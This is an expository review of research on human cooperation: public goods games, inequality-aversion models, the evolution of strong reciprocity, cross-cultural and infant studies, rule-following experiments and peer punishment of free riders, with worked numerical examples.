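Another reply is that rules often cost little compared with what they achieve. In *Improving voluntary public good provision by a non-governmental, endogenous matching mechanism*, Reif, Rübbelke and Löschel let groups of three pay to set up a version of Falkinger's scheme. Each player had 50 tokens and first decided how many to spend on the scheme. If the group spent *E* tokens in total, the rate was 1 − 1/(1 + *E*), so 1 token bought a rate of a half and 2 tokens bought two thirds. The players then decided how much to contribute to the public good.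 Only a few groups ended up without a scheme, and contributions were higher than in groups that could not set one up.

This shows that people will sometimes pay for rules that bind them, but the experiment made it easy. Without the scheme, selfish players would earn 150 points each. If one of them alone bought a rate of two thirds, the payoff formula implies that this player would earn about 164 points and the other two 170 each. Each would rather that someone else paid, but any of them would gain by paying. This is the game of chicken, which Taylor thought was very common. It is easier to solve than a problem in which no member gains by acting alone, as may be the case when policing a forest day and night costs far more than the benefit to any one member.

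Unequal interests can help for the same reason. Ostrom recalls Olson's argument that a group is more likely to get a public good if a few members have a much stronger interest in it than the rest. A farmer with half the land along a canal might pay for a guard even if nobody else does. But that farmer may also write rules that suit large farms. Other researchers Ostrom cites expect inequality to cause conflict over who should pay and who should benefit.

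Outsiders can also take on the burden of starting. In five of the six countries where Slough and colleagues introduced monitoring, at least 80 per cent of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter. In Brazil, far fewer took it up, and monitoring declined over the year. Purohit mentions that the local partners had a weaker presence there and that the measuring instruments failed in some communities. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to start monitoring if their leaders, or the community as a whole, found it hard to coordinate. Outside help may therefore achieve least where communities have the most trouble making their own rules.

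A community can also begin with a small rule that brings quick benefits. Fishing villages around Velondriake in Madagascar agreed to close some octopus grounds temporarily. According to *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*, the closures were cheap to organise and increased the catch. Afterwards the villages formed a governing committee, banned destructive fishing methods and set up six permanent reserves, which they enforced themselves. Communities in Vanuatu and Indonesia followed a similar path. The early success may have convinced people that organising was worthwhile, but villages willing to try the first closure may also have been more willing than others to go further.

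None of these replies explains why a selfish member would keep doing burdensome, unpaid enforcement work. In the Ethiopian forests, the people who cooperated conditionally in the game did much of that work. Some of them may have had selfish reasons for patrolling, such as wanting a good reputation or owning a large herd that needed the forest. But self-interest alone would not easily explain why a grazing ban worked so much better where more members were willing to return an anonymous partner's contribution at their own expense.

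## Is the motive to cooperate innate?

Some researchers explain people's willingness to reciprocate a stranger's contribution as innate, but they can mean quite different things by "innate".

People who call the motive to cooperate innate may mean that people have evolved social preferences, so that they care about what others get as well as what they get themselves. Or they may mean, as Ostrom does, that people have evolved an ability to learn norms, so whether they share with strangers would depend on the norms they grow up with. A third view is that people have evolved strategies that serve their own long-run interest. On this view, they are generous to strangers because, for most of human history, they might well have met the same stranger again.

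Someone who follows such a strategy need not be calculating. People may feel real affection for a partner, and affection may have evolved because partners tended to repay it. Social preferences and long-run interest could therefore both help explain why the same person cooperates.

The evidence can still favour one view over another. If people have evolved social preferences, these should appear early in childhood and in every society, and should persist when people are sure that nobody will repay them. If people mainly inherit an ability to learn norms, generosity should vary widely between societies, and children should become more like the adults around them with age. If cooperation is a strategy for long relationships, people should be more generous at any hint that they will meet again.

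### A dislike of unequal payoffs

The parameter β, which measures how much people dislike being ahead, comes from a model of social preferences by Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). The full model also includes a dislike of being behind, measured by α. If there are *n* players and player *i* receives $x_i$, that player's satisfaction is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

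Fehr and Schmidt assume that β, a person's dislike of being ahead, is at least 0 but less than 1, and that α, their dislike of being behind, is at least as large as β. In a two-person game, someone with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer partner lose $1.25.

Suppose three people in the four-player game contribute all their tokens. For each token the fourth player keeps, that player earns 0.6 more but moves one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers the player's satisfaction by β. The fourth player therefore contributes only if β is at least 0.6. With a β of 0.7, contributing everything gives a satisfaction of 32, and keeping all 20 tokens gives 44 − 0.7 × 20 = 30. With a β of 0.5, keeping everything gives 34, so the player free rides.

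Even people who strongly dislike being ahead won't contribute unless enough others do. Suppose one player never contributes and the other three contribute equal amounts. If one of these three keeps back a token, that player gains 0.6 and is one token less far behind the free rider, which is worth α/3. But the player also moves ahead of the two other contributors, which costs 2β/3. Contributing is worthwhile only if

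$$\frac{2\beta}{3} \ge 0.6 + \frac{\alpha}{3}, \quad\text{or}\quad 2\beta - \alpha \ge 1.8.$$

Nobody in the model can meet this condition, because 2β − α is never larger than β, and β is less than 1. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the only equilibrium in such a group is for everybody to contribute nothing. A group without a free rider can cooperate, but it can also end up with no contributions, since nobody wants to be the only contributor.

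Fehr and Schmidt chose values of β, a person's dislike of being better off than others, to match offers in bargaining experiments: 0.6 for 40 per cent of people, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0 for 30 per cent. In a four-player game with a return of 0.5, a player needs a β above 0.5 to contribute. The chance that all four players have one is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, so the model predicts hardly any cooperation. In the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players in the experiments they reviewed contributed nothing. A population can therefore look almost entirely selfish even when many people in it care about fairness.

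Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't explain why contributions start higher and then fall, because it describes only the behaviour people settle into. It also predicts that someone dividing money with a passive partner will give either half or nothing, but in one such experiment about 60 per cent of people gave something in between. The model can explain this if people mind large advantages more than small ones, but that makes it more complicated.

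The model also does not explain where α and β come from. Someone who learned at home that it is wrong to take more than others could have the same β as someone who inherited a dislike of inequality.

### How could strong reciprocity evolve?

Some economists and anthropologists think that people are strong reciprocators, who cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when they don't expect to recover what they give up by doing so. In *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire*, Gintis accepts that self-interested reciprocity, such as returning a favour to keep a useful friend, is important among humans, but doesn't think it can explain human social life by itself.

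Since free riders do better than cooperators within a group, natural selection can favour strong reciprocity only if something offsets their advantage. Gintis uses an equation by the geneticist George Price that separates selection within groups from selection between them. Suppose contributing lowers a person's reproductive success by *c* and raises the group's total by *b*, shared equally. Let *F* be the share of all variation in contributing that lies between groups. *F* is 1 if every group consists entirely of contributors or entirely of free riders, and 0 if every group has the same mixture. Contributing then spreads if

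$$F b > c.$$

In the four-player game, a token costs its contributor 1 and adds 1.6 to the group's total, so *F* has to be more than 0.625. Samuel Bowles estimated that genetic differences between hunter-gatherer groups give a value of only about 0.08. Bowles, Gintis, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have argued, with different emphases, that culture helps to close this gap:

1. People copy successful neighbours and common customs. Members of a group come to behave alike, while neighbouring groups remain different, so *F* can be much larger for customs than for genes.
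2. Groups punish people who break their customs. If free riders lose 0.9 tokens for each token they withhold, contributors are at a disadvantage of only 0.1, and *F* has to exceed only 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06. Punishing also costs little once free riders are rare.
3. Groups with cooperative customs are more likely to win wars and survive hard times, and other groups may imitate them.
4. In these groups, people who learn rules easily and feel guilt or shame avoid punishment, so they leave more children. Over many generations, the customs change which genes are common.

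This explanation combines norm learning with social preferences, since people come to want to follow the rules they have learned. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues criticise models of this kind in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), pointing out that punishment can preserve almost any custom, including a harmful one. Something else therefore has to favour cooperative customs. The explanation relies heavily on competition between groups for this, but it is hard to establish how often groups replaced or imitated each other in the distant past.

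### Games in fifteen societies

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students or people recruited online in rich countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports on games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and Henrich and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2005. The main game was the ultimatum game, which Cameron also ran in Indonesia, where rejecting an offer leaves both people with nothing. In the usual experiments, most people offer between 40 and 50 per cent of the money and almost nobody offers less than 20.

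The results varied much more across the fifteen societies. The Machiguenga in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average and almost never rejected an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each whale according to detailed rules, offered 58 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

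People made higher offers on average in societies where they bought and sold more, or where their livelihoods depended more on working with people outside the family. Individual characteristics such as age and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. In Kenya, Orma herders recognised the public goods game as similar to *harambee*, a system in which households contribute to local projects such as schools.

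Gintis argues that people treat an unfamiliar game like the most similar situation they know. He cites an ultimatum experiment in which players knew their winnings would go to a team. Proposers offered much less than usual and responders rarely objected, presumably because the game seemed more like a contest than an occasion to share.

Behaviour in all fifteen societies departed from the model of pure self-interest, as one would expect if everybody had some social preferences. But the large differences between societies fit norm learning better. The sample was small, and the researchers relied partly on their own judgement to rank the societies by involvement in markets. In a second project, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues instead measured how much of their food people bought, and again found fairer offers where people relied more on markets. Self-interest could explain some of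 this too, because people who trade with strangers have more reason to seem fair to them.

### Helping in early childhood

Young children have had less time to learn norms. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. In one task, an adult dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In the comparison, the adult threw the peg down on purpose and didn't reach for it. Across a set of such tasks, 22 of the children helped at least once, without reward or praise. Three young chimpanzees also handed over objects that a person was reaching for, so this kind of helping may not depend on human norms. But people had raised these chimpanzees, and passing someone a peg is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up most of one's earnings in the four-player game.

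By the time children are 18 months old, their parents have had plenty of time to encourage helping. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* that infants under 15 months helped about twice as often when adults encouraged and praised them. Older infants helped as much without encouragement and praise as with them. Children may therefore be born with some interest in what other people are trying to do and learn from adults how to help them.

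Researchers have also looked for social preferences in infants too young to help. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the infants were allowed to reach for either the second or the third character, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the one that had helped.

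A much larger study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not confirm this. The ManyBabies project combined results from 567 infants in 37 laboratories, and about 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half. The researchers concluded that the preference either is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or does not exist. They used films instead of a live show, which may have made the scene harder to follow, but the original result is now poor evidence for an innate preference.

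Older children provide better evidence for norm learning. *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies* (Bailey House and colleagues, 2013) compared children and adults in six societies. When sharing meant getting less themselves, young children behaved much the same in all six. From middle childhood, children became more like the adults of their own society.

### Do people cooperate before they think?

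In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more in public goods games when they decided quickly. This seemed to suggest that the first impulse is to cooperate and that selfishness takes thought. In one of their experiments, people who had to decide quickly gave 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment and found that people under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less.

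The original analysis had left out everyone who broke the time limits, which raised the difference to 15.3 points. The same exclusion in the new runs gave a difference of 10.4 points. But 66 per cent of people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of those who had to wait answered too soon, so leaving these people out means comparing naturally fast deciders with almost everyone in the other group.

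Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 65 per cent of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 50 per cent. If only the quick deciders meet a deadline, those who meet it give an average of 65 per cent. A group told to wait includes both types and gives an average of 55 per cent. Time pressure would then seem to raise giving by 10 percentage points, even though it doesn't change how much anyone gives.

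In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found that people gave about 6 points more when researchers encouraged intuition. The analysis left out people who had not followed the instructions. Including everyone and adding newer experiments reduces the difference to about 2 points. Most of that comes from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without them, the difference is about 1 point and could be due to chance. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), Capraro warns that people who get such explicit instructions may choose whatever they think an emotional person would choose.

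A later meta-analysis by Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, suggests that intuition is mainly protective, leading people to avoid harm to themselves, avoid harming others and dislike having less than others. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the dislike of having less is α, which makes people unwilling to be the only contributor, whereas contributing depends on β, the dislike of having more.

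Even a large effect of time pressure wouldn't have shown that cooperation is innate, because people can learn to do things automatically. Most adults read without having to think about it, for example, but they had to learn how. Rand's own explanation was that people form habits in everyday life, where cooperation usually benefits them, and carry those habits into the laboratory.

### A psychology built for repeated dealings

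People might also have inherited something like Rand's habit. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that nobody can be certain of never meeting a particular person again. Someone who cheats a stranger and then keeps meeting them may lose years of mutual help, which is worth more than the one favour they would lose by helping a stranger they never see again.

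Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and that people who meet again have *N* rounds together on average, counting the first. Let *p* be the chance that they meet again and *q* the chance that the partner is a reciprocator, who helps in the first round and then copies what the other person did last. Compared with always defecting, reciprocating costs 1 in the first round. If the two meet again and the partner also reciprocates, it brings in 2 in each later round. It therefore pays if

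$$2pq(N-1) > 1.$$

The table shows how likely another meeting must be before reciprocating pays.

| Average rounds if they meet again | All partners reciprocate | Half reciprocate | One in ten reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 25% | Never pays |
| 10 | 5.6% | 11% | 56% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 26% |

If ongoing relationships last ten rounds and half the population reciprocates, helping a stranger is worthwhile even with an 85 per cent chance of never seeing them again. When reciprocators are rare, helping strangers is much riskier, so this calculation better explains how generosity persists than how it began.

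Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with a partner and saw an imperfect clue to whether they would play again. In one set of simulations, agents judged the clue as accurately as possible, and natural selection determined how often they cooperated when they believed they would play only once. In the other set, agents always defected when they believed they would play only once, but selection determined how much evidence they needed to believe it. In both sets, selection favoured agents who sometimes cooperated in single encounters, even though groups did not compete with each other.

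On this view, an experimenter's promise that players will never meet again is only one of several clues about whether they will. If the other players seem to belong to the same community, people may behave as though they could meet again, even if they don't consciously expect to. But the simulated agents played in pairs and could recognise a partner they met again, whereas players in an anonymous group of four usually can't tell who did what.

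Krasnow and colleagues (2015) extended the argument to groups. In their simulations, a punished free rider cooperates in future whenever the punisher is present, so punishing can benefit the punisher directly. In the four-player game, a punisher who gets a free rider to contribute 20 tokens gains 8 tokens in every later round they play together. If punishing costs 10 tokens, the punisher has a net gain after two such rounds.

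In many earlier models, punishers punished every free rider every time. Krasnow and colleagues let agents punish only some of the time, which spread the burden of punishing among them, and moved agents between overlapping groups, where they kept meeting free riders they hadn't yet punished. Under these conditions, cooperation and punishment evolved because they benefited individuals, even in fairly large groups. But no one in the model could punish cooperators. If people in real groups do, cooperation may be harder to sustain than in the simulations.

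Supporters of strong reciprocity, such as Ernst Fehr and Henrich in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), reply that people are quite good at telling single encounters from repeated ones. In an experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, people in ultimatum games held out for more when future partners would know how they had behaved, but still rejected low offers when nobody would find out. This is strong evidence against the idea that people simply mistake the laboratory for village life. It is weaker evidence against Delton and colleagues, whose model also predicts that people will respond to such clues but will not become completely selfish when they are unlikely to meet again.

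Efferson, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Super-additive Cooperation*. In their models, repeated interactions no longer reliably supported cooperation once they allowed strategies that earlier work had mostly left out. Competition between groups alone didn't reliably support it either, partly because the groups quickly became too similar. Combining the two supported cooperation much better, and often produced agents who reciprocated generously within their own group and grudgingly with outsiders.

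Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea. This fits a history in which people both dealt with each other repeatedly and competed as groups. But people could also have learned to treat outsiders this way from their communities' norms, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern they inherited.

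## What do social norms add to motives and incentives?

Two villages can have the same payoffs and equally kind or selfish people, yet one may clear its canal every spring while the other lets it silt up. Norms could explain the difference because they depend on what people expect of each other. By the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and to think that people ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people with this preference conform only if they believe that others will. A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it. In the second village, every farmer may be willing to dig if the others do, but stay home because they think the others probably won't.

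Farmers might also dig for reasons other than a norm. A farmer who digs out of habit doesn't think about what the neighbours are doing. One with a personal moral rule digs even if the neighbours stay at home and see nothing wrong with staying there. A convention, such as driving on the right, solves a coordination problem, so nobody gains by breaking it alone. A convention is enough if all the farmers want to dig and only need to agree on a day, but not if each would rather stay at home while the others dig.

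Cooperation depends on the payoffs, how much people trust each other, whether they identify with the group and how much they would lose if others let them down. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, argues that this counts against some theorists' suggestion that people learn to cooperate where it benefits everyone and then carry on out of habit, because a habit of this kind should hardly vary with the situation.

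### A cost for breaking the rule

A simple model adds a norm to the four-player game. Suppose the norm is to contribute all 20 tokens, and breaking it while the others keep it feels as bad to player *i* as losing $k_i$ tokens. The reason could be guilt or fear of disapproval. If $\pi_i$ is what the player earns, the player's satisfaction is

$$U_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i - k_i & \text{if player } i \text{ breaks a norm that the others keep} \\ \pi_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

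Free riding always gains a player 12 tokens, so people with a *k* above 12 contribute if they expect the others to, and keep their tokens otherwise. The table shows the choice for someone with a *k* of 15.

| The other three players | Satisfaction from contributing 20 | Satisfaction from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 32 | 44 − 15 = 29 |
| None contributes | 8 | 20 |

If all four players are like this, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which everybody contributes and one in which nobody does. Players' beliefs about each other decide which one they reach. Suppose a player thinks that the other three will all contribute with probability *p* and will otherwise all keep their tokens. Contributing is better if *pk* is more than 12. Someone with a *k* of 15 has to be over 80 per cent sure that the others will contribute, and someone with a *k* of 24 over 50 per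 cent sure. A person with a *k* below 12 free rides whatever they believe.

Four people who all want to follow the norm can therefore still put nothing in the pot. This partly answers Taylor's objection that such people have no collective action problem.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness can also produce two equilibria, but if one player is certain to free ride, everyone else stops contributing. A norm can be more robust. Three players keep contributing despite a fourth who free rides if each has a *k* above 12 and thinks the rule still holds when two of the other three players follow it.

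A norm can also reduce the fine needed to prevent free riding. A player with a *k* of 8 would free ride without a fine, but a fine of 5 tokens, if it is certain to be imposed, is enough to make the player contribute as long as the others do. If the others stop contributing, the fine has to exceed 12 tokens.

Some field evidence fits the idea of two equilibria. In public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, groups split into those that kept cooperating at a high level and those that stayed at a low one, according to *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025). Norms may be the cause, but the study's model can't separate their effect from that of reputation or sanctions.

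### Waiting at a red light

A public goods game is poorly suited to measuring *k*, because kindness and the hope of future gains can also lead people to contribute. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, removed these motives in experiments with 14,034 people, nearly all of them online. Each participant, alone and anonymous, moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds, but they could go through it at any time. They read that the quickest people would earn the most, and then that the rule was to wait for green. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. People who waited typically earned 35 cents instead of 85.

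At the traffic light, 70 per cent of people followed the rule to wait, although neither self-interest nor concern for others gave them a reason to. The figure was 58 per cent among people who first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn them, so some of the others probably hadn't noticed that waiting cost them money. About 60 per cent followed the rule in a version without a traffic light, and in a laboratory test with 103 students in Nottingham. Across the main experiments, the rate was between 55 and 70 per cent.

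The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports one exception, a 2021 repeat of the task in which only 25 per cent of 381 people followed the rule. The researchers distrust this result because 60 per cent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. These are good reasons for doubt, but even among people who said they were new to the task, only 32 per cent followed the rule. The usual rate may depend heavily on who takes part. Repetition alone doesn't seem to lower it, since people in the original experiments who did the task three times without seeing anyone else followed the rule more often the second and third times than the first.

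Even this pointless rule created expectations. When Gächter and colleagues asked other people to judge the task, about 90 per cent thought that most people would call breaking the rule inappropriate. The median guess was that 60 per cent of people would follow it, which was close to the share who did.

Gächter and colleagues tested whether such expectations affect behaviour by asking 317 people what they would do in five situations. For about half of them, the situations differed in how many others followed the rule, from under 20 per cent to over 80, and for the rest, in how many others disapproved of breaking it.

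| Response | When the share who follow the rule varies | When the share who disapprove of breaking it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 20% | 19% |
| Always breaks | 34% | 29% |
| Follows once the share is high enough | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

About three in ten people therefore behaved as Bicchieri's definition suggests. The true share may be higher, because the experiment varied only one expectation at a time and some people may need both. Across all participants, rule-following rose from 29 per cent when the smallest share of others followed the rule to 56 per cent when the largest share did.

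The fifth who always followed the rule are harder to explain by expectations. *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (Kelly and Davis, 2017) contrasts Bicchieri's account with one that starts from the psychological mechanisms by which people acquire norms. The second kind of account may explain these people better, because someone who has internalized a rule may follow it whatever others do.

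Other people's choices also influenced whether people followed the rule, but bad examples had more effect than good ones. Gächter and colleagues had people do the task again while watching between one and six earlier participants. Without anyone to watch, 77 per cent followed the rule on this second attempt. The rate was slightly higher among people who saw only others who waited, but the difference could be due to chance. When one person in a group of two or more went through the red light, rule-following fell by about 8 percentage points. It fell further as the proportion of rule-breakers grew, but 55 per cent still waited after seeing all six others break the rule. Some of the effect lasted into a third attempt, which people again made alone.

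In a last set of experiments, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Some participants also faced a 10 or 90 per cent chance that the computer would check their choice and take all their earnings if they had broken the rule. For the last column of the table, separate participants described what they would do in different situations.

| Consequences of breaking the rule | Followed the rule | Would follow it whatever others did or thought |
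|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| Charity loses a dollar | 61% | 39% |
| Charity loses a dollar, 10% chance of a penalty | 62% | 41% |
| Charity loses a dollar, 90% chance of a penalty | 78% | 57% |

The harm to the charity raised rule-following by about 7 points. Adding a 10 per cent chance of a penalty made almost no difference, while a 90 per cent chance added 16 points. Breaking the rule gained a person about 50 cents. With a 10 per cent chance of a penalty, they lost 8.5 cents on average, so breaking the rule still paid. With a 90 per cent chance, they lost about 77 cents on average, which was more than they gained.

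The incentive account therefore correctly predicts which penalty would work. It is much less accurate about how many people follow the rule, since it implies that nobody would in the first three rows and that everyone who is risk-averse or risk-neutral would in the last row. The last column suggests that harm and penalties also make compliance depend less on what others do. A strong enough penalty might therefore keep people following a rule even when they no longer trust each other to follow it.

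Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, and that concern for others and penalties add to it. This fairly describes their experiment, but the balance could easily change where following a rule costs more than 50 cents or breaking it does serious harm.

### Does obedience predict cooperation?

Participants may have waited only because a researcher told them to. Experimenters usually try to avoid this influence, but Gächter and colleagues reply that rules are by nature demands on people, so obedience is what they set out to study. This reply is convincing for laws and managers' instructions, but less so for norms that no authority has set. A person might obey a researcher who is paying them and still feel no obligation to the neighbours who share their canal.

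An earlier experiment is a better test because it measured obedience and then had the same people play a game in which nobody told them what to do. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) had students in Maastricht walk a figure past five red lights. Waiting for green at all five cost them 2 euros, and 62.5 per cent did it. When the instructions explained when the lights would change but didn't call waiting a rule, 12.5 per cent waited that long.

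Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then ranked 72 of the students within sets of eight by how long they had waited. Without telling the students, they put the four who had waited longest in each set in one group and the other four in another. Each group played ten rounds of a public goods game with a return of 0.5 per token.

| Group | Average contribution in round 1 | Average contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
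| Students who waited longer | 58% | 64% |
| Students who waited less | 58% | 29% |
| Unsorted students | 60% | 41–43% |

Contributions held up only in the groups of students who had waited longer. In the unsorted groups, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found no link between how long a student had waited and how much that student contributed. This is evidence against the explanation that students who waited longer are kinder, since kind people should also give more than others in mixed groups. They conclude that the norm in this game is to contribute if others do. People who care about norms therefore keep cooperating among themselves, but contribute less when others do.

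Separate evidence on what people thought was right supports this. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov asked other students to rate possible contributions. The students called large contributions appropriate in every situation, but they judged keeping one's tokens less harshly when the rest of the group had contributed little.

The experiment had only nine groups of each sorted kind, and many students in the less obedient groups had waited at every light. The evidence that rule-followers in mixed groups respond more strongly to others was borderline. Gächter and colleagues found that people who wait tend to describe themselves as patient, so some of the obedient students may have cooperated because they thought further ahead. Still, the comparison shows that willingness to follow a pointless rule is related to cooperation. That willingness isn't enough, though, because contributions fell in ordinary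 mixed groups even though most people in the population obeyed the rule.

Norms also don't explain every case in which people copy each other. Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton studied a game in which two workers each chose how hard to work for an employer. The second worker's effort depended on the first's, although neither worker's effort affected the other's payoff. A model in which people care about unequal payoffs explained this better than one based on the norms the researchers measured, and it also predicted how the second worker's response changed when they changed the game.

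It's also unclear how far these results apply outside Western Europe and the United States. In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) ran another abstract task in five countries and found that people made similar choices in all of them. The willingness to follow a stated rule may therefore be widespread, even though the games in fifteen small societies showed that people differ greatly in what they think the rules are.

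### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

If people take their norms from a particular group, a violation by one of its members should weaken the norm more than a violation by an outsider. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (2025), Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues tested this with 7,033 people in the United States. They first divided participants by whether they saw a dress in a well-known photograph as blue and black or white and gold. In a pilot study, this division made people favour their own group about as much as being a Democrat or a Republican did.

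Participants then moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid a dollar and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the one that paid less. Before choosing, each participant watched seven earlier participants choose. When all seven followed the rule, 60.2 per cent of people also followed it, compared with 54.5 per cent when one of the seven broke it.

The effect of a violation did not clearly depend on the rule-breaker's group. One violation lowered rule-following by 8 points when all seven earlier participants belonged to the participant's own group, and by 5.6 points when all seven belonged to the other group. The 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. But with about 700 people in each condition, a rough calculation puts the true gap between about −5 and 10 points, so this comparison can't rule out a substantial effect of group membership.

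Bicchieri and colleagues add that nobody had a moral view about which branch to take, and that the rule was unrelated to what it meant to belong to either group. Real norms often involve moral views and help define what it means to belong to a group. In a public goods experiment, Lapinski (2017) found that people who identified more strongly with their group were more influenced by what they thought its members did. Group identity may therefore matter more for contributing to a shared good than for following an arbitrary instruction.

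### Norms that harm the group

The definition of a norm doesn't require it to help anybody. The cost *k* can keep people following a wasteful rule as easily as a useful one. If the norm in the four-player game were to keep one's tokens, it would make cooperation even harder. A norm can also survive when most people privately dislike it, because each may follow it to avoid disapproval, wrongly believing that the others support it.

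Incentives meant to help the group can create harmful norms. Kitts (2006), in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, used computer simulations to study groups whose members respond both to rewards for contributing and to pressure from each other. The outcome depended on how valuable the rewards were, how much members had to compete for them and how effectively members could influence each other. Under many conditions, members encouraged each other to contribute, which reinforced the effect of the rewards, but under some conditions they pressed each other not to.

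The four-player game shows how competition for a reward can do this. Suppose an outsider pays a bonus of 30 tokens to each player who contributes everything. When all four do, each ends up with 32 + 30 = 62 tokens. Each player also gains 8 tokens from every other player's contribution, so all have a reason to encourage one another. Suppose instead that the outsider offers a single prize of 120 tokens, shared equally among those who contribute everything.

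| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total, including the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | – | 248 |
| 3 | 64 | 44 | 236 |
| 2 | 76 | 36 | 224 |
| 1 | 128 | 28 | 212 |

Each player still earns more by contributing, but would now like the others to stop. If one player stops, the other three each earn 2 more tokens, while the group loses 12. Students graded against each other are in a similar position, since each gains if the others study less.

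Whether this wish becomes a norm depends on how much influence the players have over each other. If they have none, all four contribute and collect their share of the prize. In a close-knit group, pressure against "showing off" may outweigh the reward. A cohesive group can therefore do worse than a group of strangers, contrary to the usual expectation. According to *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, a later mathematical analysis of the same model, second-order free riding, which usually harms a group, can also help it by weakening a harmful norm when members leave its enforcement to others.

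These results come from a model, so they show that incentives can produce harmful norms but not how often they do. It can also be hard to say whom a norm harms. Factory workers paid by the piece may disapprove of anyone who works too fast, because they expect the manager to respond by cutting the rate. The norm reduces the firm's output, but it may protect the workers' pay.

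## Who bears the cost of punishing free riders, and does the group gain?

Most rules and norms need someone to enforce them. In peer punishment, an ordinary group member gives up money, time or a friendship to make a free rider worse off. If the free rider then starts contributing, everyone benefits, including the second-order free riders who left the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) therefore describe punishment as itself a public good.

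### What a punisher pays and gains

In the four-player game, a free rider among three contributors earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 they would earn by contributing. If players can punish each other after every round, and each token they spend takes three from the target, a lone punisher has to spend more than 4 tokens to outweigh the free rider's gain of 12. In the table, one contributor spends 5, and the free rider loses 15 and contributes from then on.

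| | Round with punishment | Next round | Total | Total if nobody punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 19 | 32 | 51 | 48 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 24 | 32 | 56 | 48 |
| Free rider | 29 | 32 | 61 | 88 |
| Whole group | 96 | 128 | 224 | 232 |

Punishment takes 5 tokens from the punisher and 15 from the free rider. The reformed free rider then contributes 20 tokens a round, which returns 8 to each member, so after two rounds the punisher is 3 tokens better off than if nobody had punished. The group comes out ahead only after three rounds, because the new contributions raise its total earnings by 12 tokens a round and it must first recover the 20 lost to punishment.

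*When Punishment Pays* argues that punishing benefits the punisher under a wide range of conditions typical of laboratory games, and so poses no second-order dilemma there. That conclusion seems too strong, because the other two contributors gain 8 tokens each and the punisher only 3. The three are again in a game of chicken, where each would rather someone else punished, and the free rider carries on while they wait.

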